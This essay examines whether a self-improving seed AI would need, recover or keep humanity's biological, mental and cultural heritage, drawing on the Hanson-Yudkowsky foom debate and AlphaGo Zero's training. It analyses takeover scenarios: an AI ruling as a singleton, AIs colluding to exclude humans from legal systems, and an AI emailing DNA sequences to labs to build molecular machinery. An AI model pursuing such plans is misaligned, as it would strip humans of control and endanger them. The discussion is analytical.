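# Would a Self-Improving AI That Starts from Scratch Discard Humanity's Heritage?

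## The claim and the three questions inside it

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence built to improve its own design, so that it could start with modest abilities and become far more capable. In one view, such a system would work out everything it needs from its own design and raw data. It would have little use for human biology, psychology or culture, and could erase all three once it controlled the world.

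The economist Robin Hanson wrote that description in December 2008, during an online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson rejects the view he was summarizing, and Yudkowsky, its supposed holder, disowned the summary. In Hanson's wording, the AI "reinvents everything from scratch using only its architecture and raw data". He wrote that earlier heritage "can be erased", not that it will be. The exceptions are the architecture and whatever the designers built the AI to love, so other parts of the past might survive if the designers built it to love them.

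### Seed AI and self-improvement

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published by the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the early definition of a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means that an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one still. A seed AI is supposed to get better at improving itself, whereas a chess program that practises gets better at chess. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to Yudkowsky's early writing. His default scenario in 2001 was that a single seed AI would become superintelligent, develop advanced technology about as fast as physical materials allow, and so gain, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world.

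The underlying argument dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. For about half a century this was an abstract idea. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how quickly it then became something that companies pursue by name. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI help with coding. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports both figures and adds that Anthropic commissioned the METR study and redacted the evidence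 METR found most useful.

The process inside these companies looks unlike the 2001 scenario. Hanson describes a single AI with little outside help and almost no human material. The companies use AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centers, and their models have already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that recursive improvement does not require one AI rewriting itself. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research therefore does not yet show whether an AI could do without its human inheritance.

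### Architecture, content and heritage

A mind's architecture is the general design by which it learns and reasons, and its content is the particular knowledge, skills and values it holds. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with the hippocampus, a part of the brain that handles memory. Genes carry a limited amount of information about how to wire it, but it goes on to encode a lifetime of memories. Because architecture is bounded in this way and content is open-ended, someone might hope to write down an architecture and leave the machine to collect the content.

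In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) similarly separate "genetic" self-improvement, which changes an AI's code and hardware designs, from "memetic" self-improvement, which works through reusable products such as proofs, papers, software tools and training data. On their account, the genetic side determines how intelligent a design could become with ideal data and computing power, and the memetic side affects what an actual system can do. They think the genetic side could matter much more for AI than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared, because an AI can alter its own code quickly and in fine detail.

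Architecture and content are sometimes hard to tell apart. If a system starts out expecting events to have causes, that expectation could count as part of its design or as something it knows. Architecture is also inherited, because any team that designs a seed AI will draw on centuries of mathematics and decades of computer science. Even in the most extreme version of the claim, then, the AI depends on earlier human work.

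Heritage means what the past has accumulated and passed on. Hanson divides it into three layers. The biological layer is the design of cells and bodies, such as the immune system. The mental layer is the evolved design of human minds, such as an infant's readiness to learn whatever language it hears. The cultural layer includes knowledge, skills, institutions and values, from crop rotation to courts of law.

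Hanson adds that these layers implicitly contain beliefs and values. A taste for sugar, for example, amounts to a belief that sweet things are nourishing, which was mostly true for our ancestors, and a motive to eat them. Nobody ever had to state either one. Much of our heritage is implicit in this way and would be missing from even a complete library.

### Need, recover, keep

Whether a seed AI would "discard" all this is really three questions:

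- Need: must the AI take in inherited content to become capable?
- Recover: could it re-derive what it did not take in, and at what cost? To re-derive something is to find again, by one's own computation or experiment, what others had already found.
- Keep: once in control, would it preserve the rest?

The three questions can have different answers. A well-known proverb in the board game Go recommends a hane at the head of two stones, which means bending around the front of an opponent's line of two. An AI that learned Go by playing against itself might play superbly without ever encountering the proverb. It would probably discover the move anyway, because it is often a good move. And it might still store every recorded Go proverb, because someone asked it to or because a few pages of text take up almost no space.

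Conversely, an AI might need a vast library to learn, then have no further use for the books. So we can't tell whether an AI will preserve human culture just from knowing whether it needs that culture to learn.

### What a learning system starts with

How much inherited content an AI needs depends partly on how it learns. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large body of mostly human text, and each error leads to a small adjustment in the numbers that determine its behavior. Predicting well requires grammar, facts, styles of argument and some sense of what people want, so a pretrained model draws most of its content from the cultural layer.

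Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. It can learn this way without any examples of a person doing the task well, but somebody still has to supply the reward and a real or simulated environment.

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which the system plays against copies of itself. The opponent gets stronger as the learner does, and the games supply the training data. The method works best where the rules are exact and the winner is clear. Developers also combine the approaches by pretraining a language model on text and then applying reinforcement learning to it.

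"From scratch" means starting without human examples, though the system always starts with something, such as the rules of a game, a simulator or a scoring function. Engineers also use the phrase more loosely. Conitzer asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch, and it did so after one short prompt, without further help. Here the phrase meant that the new model did not start from an existing one, though the new model still needed text to train on.

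### What can be found again

An AI could later work out some of what it failed to take in. Convergent knowledge is knowledge that any competent inquirer could rediscover, such as a theorem or a law of physics. Babylonian scribes, for example, used the relation described by the Pythagorean theorem more than a thousand years before Pythagoras was born. If every copy and memory of the theorem vanished, anyone who studied flat triangles for long enough would find it again.

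The people who painted the caves at Lascaux, in France, many thousands of years ago presumably had a word for "horse", since they painted so many of them. Nobody wrote it down. A powerful AI could study every recorded language, learn which sounds and grammars people tend to use, and generate a million plausible Lascaux languages, but it couldn't tell which of them, if any, was the real one. The Lascaux language is path-dependent information, which means that accidents of history determined it and nobody can re-derive it once every trace is gone. Poems and a person's memories are also path-dependent.

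Suppose the lost language had 10,000 words, and an ideal linguist could narrow each one to about 1,000 equally likely forms. Picking the right form takes roughly ten bits of information (ten yes-or-no answers), so the whole vocabulary takes about 100,000 bits, or a little over twelve kilobytes. That is a tiny file to store, but once it is gone, no amount of computing power can bring it back, because computation can only work from evidence that still exists.

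Most heritage is partly convergent and partly path-dependent. The tactical point in the Go proverb is convergent, but its wording is path-dependent, and so is the fact that players made it into a proverb. A living species solves problems of chemistry and mechanics in ways an engineer might find independently, but no engineer would write its genome the same way.

Values are harder to place. If there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would come to accept, an AI could discard human ethics and later rediscover whatever was right in it. Yudkowsky considered a strong version of this idea, that some set of purely factual statements would persuade any intelligence to adopt a particular goal. He judged that such a set probably does not exist. If he is right, human values are at least partly path-dependent, and an AI can learn them only from people or from what people leave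 behind.

Knowledge that can be recovered in principle may still be hard to recover. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's, but with its scientific content limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They also point out that an AI may propose new physical laws at digital speed but would still have to test them at the speed of physical processes such as chemical reactions. Re-deriving human science would therefore take laboratories and years of waiting as well as computing time.

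### What it means to keep something

The question of whether the AI would keep humanity's heritage is sharpest if it has no rivals. This condition is usually called a singleton. Bostrom (2005), who introduced the term, defines it in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

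A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship as well as a machine. Bostrom allows that it could contain a great variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, and that a superintelligent singleton might deliberately increase its internal diversity if that served its purposes. Control by a singleton therefore doesn't settle what would survive, but it does remove a safeguard. Bostrom notes that in a world of many states, knowledge developed elsewhere can eventually reach a country that has stagnated, whereas a bad singleton would have no such neighbors. If it deleted the last copy of something path-dependent, the loss would be permanent.

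"Keep" covers several very different outcomes. The most modest is keeping a record, such as a book, a genome sequence or a film of a ceremony. A record can be very detailed. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence using molecular-scale technology to scan every neuron and synapse in a programmer's brain without harming it, producing a complete readout of the programmer's state of mind. Even this readout would be only a record while it sat in storage, since no thinking would be taking place in it.

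A brain emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", is a computer copy of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Keeping someone in this sense means running the copy, which would have new thoughts and, presumably, opinions about its situation. That takes computing power for as long as the copy runs. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original.

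The third question is whether the AI would keep living people. For a language, the three outcomes would be a dictionary and some recordings, an emulated speaker, and a town where children grow up speaking the language and changing it. An AI that recorded every person in perfect detail and then let them all die would have lost very little information, but most people would still call the result a catastrophe. Living people also take by far the most resources to keep. They need food, land, breathable air and a planet within a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI that cared only about what it could learn from them would have to compare providing all of that with storing a file.

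## The 2008 dispute between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how machine intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to quickly pull far ahead of everyone else, an event they both called "foom". Hanson expected many projects to share their improvements, so the whole economy would speed up. When Yudkowsky suggested looking deeper for the core of their disagreement, Hanson answered on December 9 with "Two Visions of Heritage", the post that describes an AI reinventing everything.

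### Two visions of heritage

Hanson began with his own view that competition produced most of the innovations in our biological, mental and cultural heritage. He thought these innovations accumulate piece by piece, as content within architectures that change only occasionally.

Older layers grow more slowly than newer ones, so people switch to the newer ones when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Hanson thought brain emulations might start to replace biological people within a century. Society would then rely far less on biology and on what hunters and farmers left behind, but still heavily on industry and on the design of the human mind. Later, somebody could build AIs by moving the contents of minds into new architectures. Beliefs and values would keep changing throughout.

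Much heritage also falls out of use in this future, one layer at a time, as newer things outcompete it. Hanson imagined that some people might survive long enough to become "ancients" at the margins of a far richer world, living on a tiny fraction of its income. He thought the newcomers would probably let them keep that income, because the newcomers would enforce limited property rights, in land or sunlight for example, to keep the peace among themselves.

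Yudkowsky commented that Hanson didn't seem very upset about values changing, and asked whether any change would strike him as a disaster. Hanson said he expected, for example, emulations that are only mildly upset at dying when many recent copies of them live on, and that this didn't seem terrible to him. He added that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be.

Hanson wrote the other vision, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, in the style of scripture. In it, a blind creator makes a race of creators who can see and love. A small team of geniuses, probably alive today, comes to understand minds more deeply than anyone before and designs a seed AI. With little warning or outside help, the AI takes over the world and rules from then on as a singleton, or God. The old heritage can vanish more thoroughly than in the Flood. God loves what the team told it to love if the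 team was wise, but otherwise the universe becomes a "vast random horror".

Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think this represents my views even poorly." Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint the whole exchange, including Hanson's offer to correct any errors that Yudkowsky pointed out.

### What Yudkowsky said he believed

Two days later, Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) listed his positions without the arguments for them. His position on learning was more moderate than Hanson's summary of it. He thought a well-designed mind should do more than a human does, with less sensory data and fewer computing operations, but it "does not use zero data". A small group of programmers acting as teachers would be enough at first, and a huge pool of electronic data would be enough later. He didn't specify what the pool would contain, but in 2008 it would almost certainly have been what people had written,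 recorded or measured, so even the efficient mind he described would have learned from human heritage.

Yudkowsky held that intelligence means being able to learn lots of things rather than knowing lots of things, and that it is mostly architecture. His example was the habit of looking for causes, as a Bayes net does. (A Bayes net is a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached.) He was willing to call this habit a kind of knowledge, but said it shows up in how a mind works as well as in what it can state.

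Yudkowsky was flexible about speed. A takeoff lasting two years would suit his argument as well as one lasting a week. A computer running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. These figures are only four powers of ten apart, which he considered a narrow range for an AI's growth to fall within.

Yudkowsky's account differed most from Hanson's on values. In what Yudkowsky called the default case, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that changes itself haphazardly. Its values may drift until it is smart enough to guarantee that further changes won't alter them, and then they stay fixed forever, though nobody chose them. Yudkowsky wanted the builders instead to keep their own values out of the AI and have it work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, a proposal he called extrapolated volition. Hanson answered that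 wanting to follow such a process is still a value the builders give the AI, and that many people would see the attempt as an act of war.

### The argument in steps

Hanson's account runs several claims together. Separating them gives an argument in six steps, and Yudkowsky held only some of them.

1. Intelligence is mostly architecture, and a few deep insights are enough to get the architecture right. Yudkowsky held this.
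2. One project could find those insights, and its AI would then improve itself until it outgrew the rest of the world. He held this too, while allowing that it might take years.
3. Such an AI would need little data. He held this, and insisted that little does not mean none.
4. It would therefore reinvent human knowledge instead of absorbing it. He did not hold this.
5. It could then erase whatever it did not need. He agreed that it would have the power.
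6. Only the architecture, and whatever its makers told it to love, would be sure to survive. He rejected this. In his good case the AI serves the values of the whole species, and in his default case even the makers' wishes may be lost.

### Cyc and Eurisko

Much of the argument over architecture concerned two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko, from the 1980s, could modify its own methods, and Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. It improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it did so because it knew so little, and that architecture was overrated. He then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand until the program knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself.

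Hanson defended Cyc in a post called "I Heart Cyc". He granted that it so far held only a small fraction of common sense, and that people complained about its logic-like format and choice of facts. But he found the size and scope of its collection spectacular. If knowing a lot mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat believed, he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge to import. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the program could still do. "Paris is the capital of France" might become "G41 G7 G902". The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as well after this change. He thought Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but would know nothing about the real world. Hanson objected that if someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with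 a random symbol, you couldn't hold a conversation, even though you would know as much as before.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Hanson predicted during the debate that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, and language models have proved him wrong. But those models also pose a problem for Yudkowsky's test. A language model receives text as fragments of words, each with an arbitrary number. It learns what "Paris" means only from the other numbers that appear around it, yet it can answer questions about Paris. Symbols can evidently carry knowledge if there are enough of them and the program can learn from how people use them. Cyc had far too few, and its staff did most of the learning for it.

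In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary he posted in 2011, Hanson conceded that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or might have the wrong content or format. He still accepted Lenat's main conclusion that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn.

### How many insights?

That summary followed a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street, where the two men returned to the question of what makes a brain powerful. Yudkowsky estimated that building a working AI would take "probably about ten" more insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality. He was sure the number was neither one nor a thousand, and he doubted it was a hundred.

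Yudkowsky based part of his reasoning on genetics. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, and he thought at least 90 percent of that was junk. The remaining genes have to build the whole body as well as the brain, so he considered the brain not very complicated compared with Windows Vista. If evolution could fit the brain's design into so little space, he argued, the design probably does not depend on thousands of separate deep ideas.

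A compact design can still absorb a lifetime of content, as the hippocampus does. Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of notes on the debate, suggests separating the top-level learning procedure from what it discovers. A short procedure can produce a vast and messy collection of skills, so Yudkowsky could be right that the procedure is simple while Hanson is right that most of a mind's power lies in the skills it produces.

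Hanson uses "content" to mean the small, modular features of a system. In 2011 he told Yudkowsky that if the improvements came as a million little pieces, he would call most of them content even if Yudkowsky called them architecture. But an AI could invent a million little improvements by itself. So even if minds need a lot of content in Hanson's sense, they might not have to inherit it from us.

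Hanson compared minds to cities to explain why accumulated content is so hard to beat. New York's roads and subways are obviously badly placed, but he predicted that few people would move to a better-designed city in the desert, because New York's value comes from all the people already there doing particular things. The argument works better for cities than for AIs, because a New Yorker who moves to the desert has to leave New York, whereas an AI can copy a library without removing anything from it.

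### Chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favorite evidence for the importance of architecture was the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA and have almost exactly the same brain areas, though some are smaller. They also know things that most of us don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch. Yet, as Yudkowsky put it, there is no branch of science in which chimpanzees do better because they have mostly the same architecture and more relevant content. A fairly small difference in architecture seems to have left them unable to do science at all.

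Hanson doubted that the difference was mainly one of intelligence. Most animals refuse to take orders, and he thought tame chimpanzees could do many jobs in our society, including some in laboratories. In his view, humans gained the ability to pass on insights through language and accumulate them over generations. Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, a bonobo who learned human skills as an infant by watching researchers try to teach them to his mother. Yudkowsky called this amazing but pointed out that Kanzi did not become a scientist.

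I find Yudkowsky more convincing on the point that inherited content is no use to a mind that can't absorb it, as a chimpanzee can't learn from a library's books. But the human brain's advantage over the chimpanzee's is largely the ability to inherit such content. History has no example of a person who did physics without inheriting a culture. The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore evidence that a mind's architecture matters, but weak evidence that an AI could do without human knowledge.

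### The people in the forest

Hanson imagined improving the mental architecture of some humans and putting them in a forest, isolated from everyone else. He thought the rest of us would still outcompete them, because we have a vast base of culture that they would lack.

Whether he is right depends on how large the improvement is. Suppose our civilization has accumulated 10,000 years' worth of discoveries, and the forest people start with none but discover things twice as fast as we do. They would catch up in 10,000 years. If they discovered things a million times as fast, they would catch up in less than four days. Hanson accepted this in principle, saying that a box in a basement would stay far behind us unless it had an "almost inconceivable advantage" at learning and discovering, or some way to inherit what we have.

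Yudkowsky thought such an advantage was quite conceivable. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, while his laptop ran at two billion cycles a second. With a speedup of only a million, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds, and all the time since Socrates would pass in about 21 hours (he said about eight). Hanson replied that people had owned fast computers for decades without an overwhelming change in economic growth, since innovation depends on having good ideas and trying them out in the right places. Yudkowsky answered that those computers had been running spreadsheets, not whatever algorithm the brain runs.

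The four-day figure leaves out the time experiments take. For example, a forest genius who wants to breed better wheat still has to wait for the wheat to grow.

The forest people also have no library. Their isolation makes the example a good test of whether a mind can do without heritage, but a poor picture of an AI with an internet connection. Yudkowsky said in the same debate that his AI would absorb a great deal of information from the internet. It wouldn't have to go through college or observe everything for itself, because "you can just cheat" and download what people already know. This is the clearest evidence that he did not expect the AI to reinvent everything. He thought it could learn a great deal directly from reality, but would have no reason to do so where people had already written down the answer.

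### Returns on thinking

Two years later, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to make the question of growth more precise. He borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics called k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. For an AI, k would be the return on reinvested thinking, or how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is 0.9, one unit leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the total stays below ten units. If k stays above 1, the total keeps growing, at a pace that depends on the size of k and the length of each round.

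Yudkowsky placed Hanson's view slightly above 1, roughly where he put the existing world economy, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed this. He put his own view well above 1. One of his reasons was that better brains don't seem to become exponentially harder to make, at least up to our level. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

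Hanson had objected to this style of reasoning in 2008. He argued that if you pick two things that plausibly speed each other up and leave out everything else, including diminishing returns, you can get math in which growth accelerates to infinity. He was also unimpressed by Yudkowsky's point that human thinking is full of visible flaws that an AI could correct. He replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

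Hanson had a better historical example in Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he foresaw much of what computers would become. His team still didn't come close to displacing anybody. Hanson argued that this was because tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that the loop had been too weak, and that an AI able to rewrite its own mind would close it in a way Engelbart's team never could. That difference is real, but we can't tell from it how large k would be. Even a very large k would leave the question of heritage open, because an AI could use its intelligence to read what humans have already discovered as easily as to rediscover it.

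### From "does not need" to "can erase"

In Hanson's sentence about erasing the past, "can erase" is ambiguous. It might mean that the AI would still work if the material were gone, that the AI could destroy the material, or that it would want to. This ambiguity is a problem because the sentence comes straight after his sentence about not needing the past, and readers can easily take the lack of need as the reason for the erasure.

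An AI can function without anything it doesn't need, but it needs more than knowledge. Even if it had re-derived every theorem in mathematics, it would stop working if nobody ran the power station. An audience member made a similar point in 2011, that building a factory takes a long time no matter how fast you can think.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI could build its own infrastructure. If it worked out how proteins fold, it could email a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory, receive the proteins within 72 hours, and use them to start making molecular machinery. The plan relies on people to run the laboratory, the email servers and the delivery trucks, so the AI has to keep a good deal of civilization going until its own infrastructure works.

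An AI would have the power to erase humanity's heritage if it were stronger than anyone who might object, regardless of how it learned. If nobody could stop it, an AI that had read every book could burn them all as easily as one that had read none. The danger also does not require a single AI that developed alone. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he also feared a takeoff spread across many AIs, because they would have no trouble coordinating to cut "the legacy humans out of their legal systems". If he was right, Hanson's ancients should worry about their land and sunlight even in the future Hanson described.

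Whether an AI would want to erase anything depends on its goals. An AI that learned everything from human libraries could still be a threat to them if its builders made it care only about a company's share price. An AI that worked out all its knowledge from telescopes and microscopes would be less of a threat to the libraries if its builders succeeded in making it care about people.

An AI that still depends on people has a reason to keep them around whatever its goals are, and learning from scratch would remove part of that reason sooner. Hanson's inference is therefore partly right, but weaker than it sounds. An AI that no longer needs our heritage has one less reason to preserve it, but may have others, and the lack of need doesn't give the AI a reason to destroy it.

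### Scoring the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, looks in the debate for predictions that events have since tested. It asks whose view would have left you more surprised by the years that followed. On that basis, 1a3orn concludes without much hesitation that Yudkowsky's view of Cyc held up better.

Hanson won the point about computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson had stressed that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. One commenter on the post put the growth in computing per training run between 2012 and 2020 at more than 10,000-fold, compared with a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of the algorithms. Another thought the 44-fold figure was too high.

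1a3orn also sided with Hanson on whether AI systems could share what they learn. Yudkowsky had expected projects to use such different designs that most improvements would stay within the project that made them. Instead the field settled largely on one kind of neural network, so an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text at once. Some commenters disagreed about learned content, pointing out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch. But few would dispute that methods spread, which makes the lone genius team in Hanson's second vision look less likely.

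1a3orn declined to name a winner on the importance of human content because neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had made a clear enough prediction. One commenter would have chosen Hanson, because the systems closest to being useful in 2023 relied very heavily on imitating human experts, and the ones that learned to play games without human help looked like an exception. But the commenter also thought it reasonable to wait for more evidence.

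I think Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Language models use a fairly simple, general architecture, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Lenat's hand-built store of facts. But they take in far more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, while the efficient minds on Yudkowsky's list were supposed to need less data than we do. He also imagined that a few programmer-teachers would come first and a huge pool of data afterward, whereas developers start with the data and bring in human teachers later.

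This is how people have built capable AI so far, but there may be other ways. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at Go without studying human games, as evidence that accumulated human skill matters little. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could do this.

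## Go and StarCraft: learning with and without human games

In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. People have played the game for thousands of years and have written a great deal about how to play it well. AlphaGo Zero learned without any of that writing and became the strongest Go program of its day.

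Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against themselves. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016. Silver and Hassabis (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new program was more powerful because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained it. David Silver, who worked on both programs, has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build a far more general learner without human data.

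### How AlphaGo Zero trained

AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search. The network used a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a board position into two outputs. One output, p, was a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The other, v, was a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that forecast the result for the player about to move. The weights started random, so both outputs were useless at first.

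Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop that improved them:

1. In each position, the program looked ahead by simulating 1,600 lines of play, which took about 0.4 seconds. The search favored moves that had led to good positions so far, as well as moves that the network recommended but the search had rarely tried. Whenever a line reached a new position, the network evaluated it, and the program updated the average score of every move along that line.
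2. The program counted how often the search had chosen each move and turned the counts into a second list of probabilities, π. It then picked a move according to π.
3. The game continued like this, with the program playing both sides, until the rules produced a winner. The program labeled every position with the result, z, which was +1 if the player about to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
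4. A training step adjusted the weights so that p came closer to π and v came closer to z. The improved network then guided the search in new games.

A single number, called the loss, measured how far off the network was:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term, (z − v)², is the squared error of the forecast. If the network gave v = 0.6 and the player won, this term is 0.16. If the player lost, it is 2.56, so the term is large when the network is confident and wrong.

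The second term, −π·log p, is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. If the search puts 80 percent on one move and 20 percent on another, the term is about 0.69 for a network that gives each move 50 percent and about 0.50 for a network that matches the search.

In the third term, θ stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. This term penalized large weights, which made the network less likely to memorize particular games. The penalty was mild because the constant c was only 0.0001.

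A program that starts by playing at random can learn from its own games because the rules determine who won. The search also compares many continuations before choosing a move, so π usually favors stronger moves than p does. Training teaches the network to predict without searching what the search found in 1,600 simulations, and the next search starts from that better guess. As a safeguard, a new version of the network replaced the best version so far only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against it.

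The search remained important even at the end. The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network had a rating of 3,055 when it played without searching. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75 percent of games.

### Did human games help or hurt?

In its first training run, the program played 4.9 million games over three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours.

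Much of AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory over AlphaGo Lee may come from better architecture rather than from the absence of human games. AlphaGo Lee had an older network design, and when Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same set of games, they found that two design changes were worth about 600 Elo points each.

For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture on expert games from an online Go server. It played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The second network still predicted human professionals' moves better, so AlphaGo Zero was evidently winning with moves that professionals would not have chosen.

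The twin, however, only imitated people. AlphaGo Master also practiced, using the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and had some hand-built features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Silver and colleagues trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, over 29 million games. This version reached 5,185 Elo, against 4,858 for Master, and won their match 89–11.

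So AlphaGo Zero did not need human games to become the best. It is less certain that human games would have held it back, as Silver and Hassabis suggested. Master's hand-built features, or a difference in the amount of training, could also explain the gap between the two programs.

Learning Go without human games took an enormous amount of practice. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would finish about 219,000. AlphaGo Zero played about 22 times that many in its three-day run and about 130 times that many in its 40-day run. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that learns more than a person does from less data. AlphaGo Zero instead needed far more games than a person, but it could produce them very quickly.

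### What it found and what it was given

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its play took some account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. By 70 hours its games were balanced and complicated.

During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over generations. At 47 hours, the one it played most was also common in professional games. It later switched to a previously unknown variation.

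AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders surprisingly late, although human players learn them very early. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture some stones and the other keeps adding a stone to escape, and the chase zigzags across the board until it meets the edge or another stone. A person can see the pattern repeating and skip to the end, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search had to follow it one move at a time, which may explain the delay. An AI that rediscovers human knowledge won't necessarily do so in the order that people did.

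Silver and colleagues report that they gave the program the rules of Go, including which moves were legal and how to score a finished game. They also gave it a network whose inputs matched the grid, and let it use the fact that Go works the same way if you rotate or reflect the board. The network's design came from research on image recognition.

The rules were by far the most valuable item, because they amounted to a perfect simulator. The program could try any move, compute exactly what the board would look like afterward, and determine who had won without human help. Medicine has no such simulator, so finding out whether a new drug works would eventually require testing it on people.

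The rules of Go are also part of human culture. Much of the skill in Go is convergent knowledge, which independent learners would each arrive at, but only if they had the rules. If every trace of Go disappeared, the game would be lost, like the language spoken by the people who painted the Lascaux cave.

### The 2017 exchange

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. He summed up his position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap." He pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better as a result. By his account, Hanson had treated such knowledge as the main barrier to a sudden jump in AI ability.

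Yudkowsky also pointed out that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple program, although Hanson expected progress to depend on many companies supplying one another with specialized parts. He added that computers had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being far beyond their reach in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

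Yudkowsky also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, and replied that people had still needed centuries to learn it. If Hanson's side now wanted to claim that the outside world contains many facts that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly, he asked them to write that assumption down so that everyone could watch for evidence against it. He doubted the assumption, partly because people manage to learn such facts from each other, and he saw no reason why an AI couldn't learn them too.

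Hanson answered that he had never expected the supply of simple, general tools to run out. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression uses simple mathematics to make superhuman predictions. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but he saw one more tool as little evidence about whether a single system could outgrow the rest of the world across the whole range of tasks in the economy. He thought most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture.

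One reader objected that earlier game programs had been complicated combinations of this kind, and that AlphaGo Zero had improved by removing parts. The objection is fair for Go, but in 2017 nobody had shown that removing parts worked equally well across many other activities. Hanson had also estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI with human-level abilities across the whole economy might take centuries. Systems much broader than AlphaGo Zero arrived within a few years, though they learned from human text, the kind of inheritance it had done without.

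On the question of heritage, Yudkowsky's argument is weakest on facts about the outside world. An AI that absorbed those facts from people would be using its inheritance, just like the AI he earlier imagined downloading what people already know. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go contained everything it needed to know, but wheat farming and French can't be learned from a set of rules alone.

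### Gaps in self-taught play

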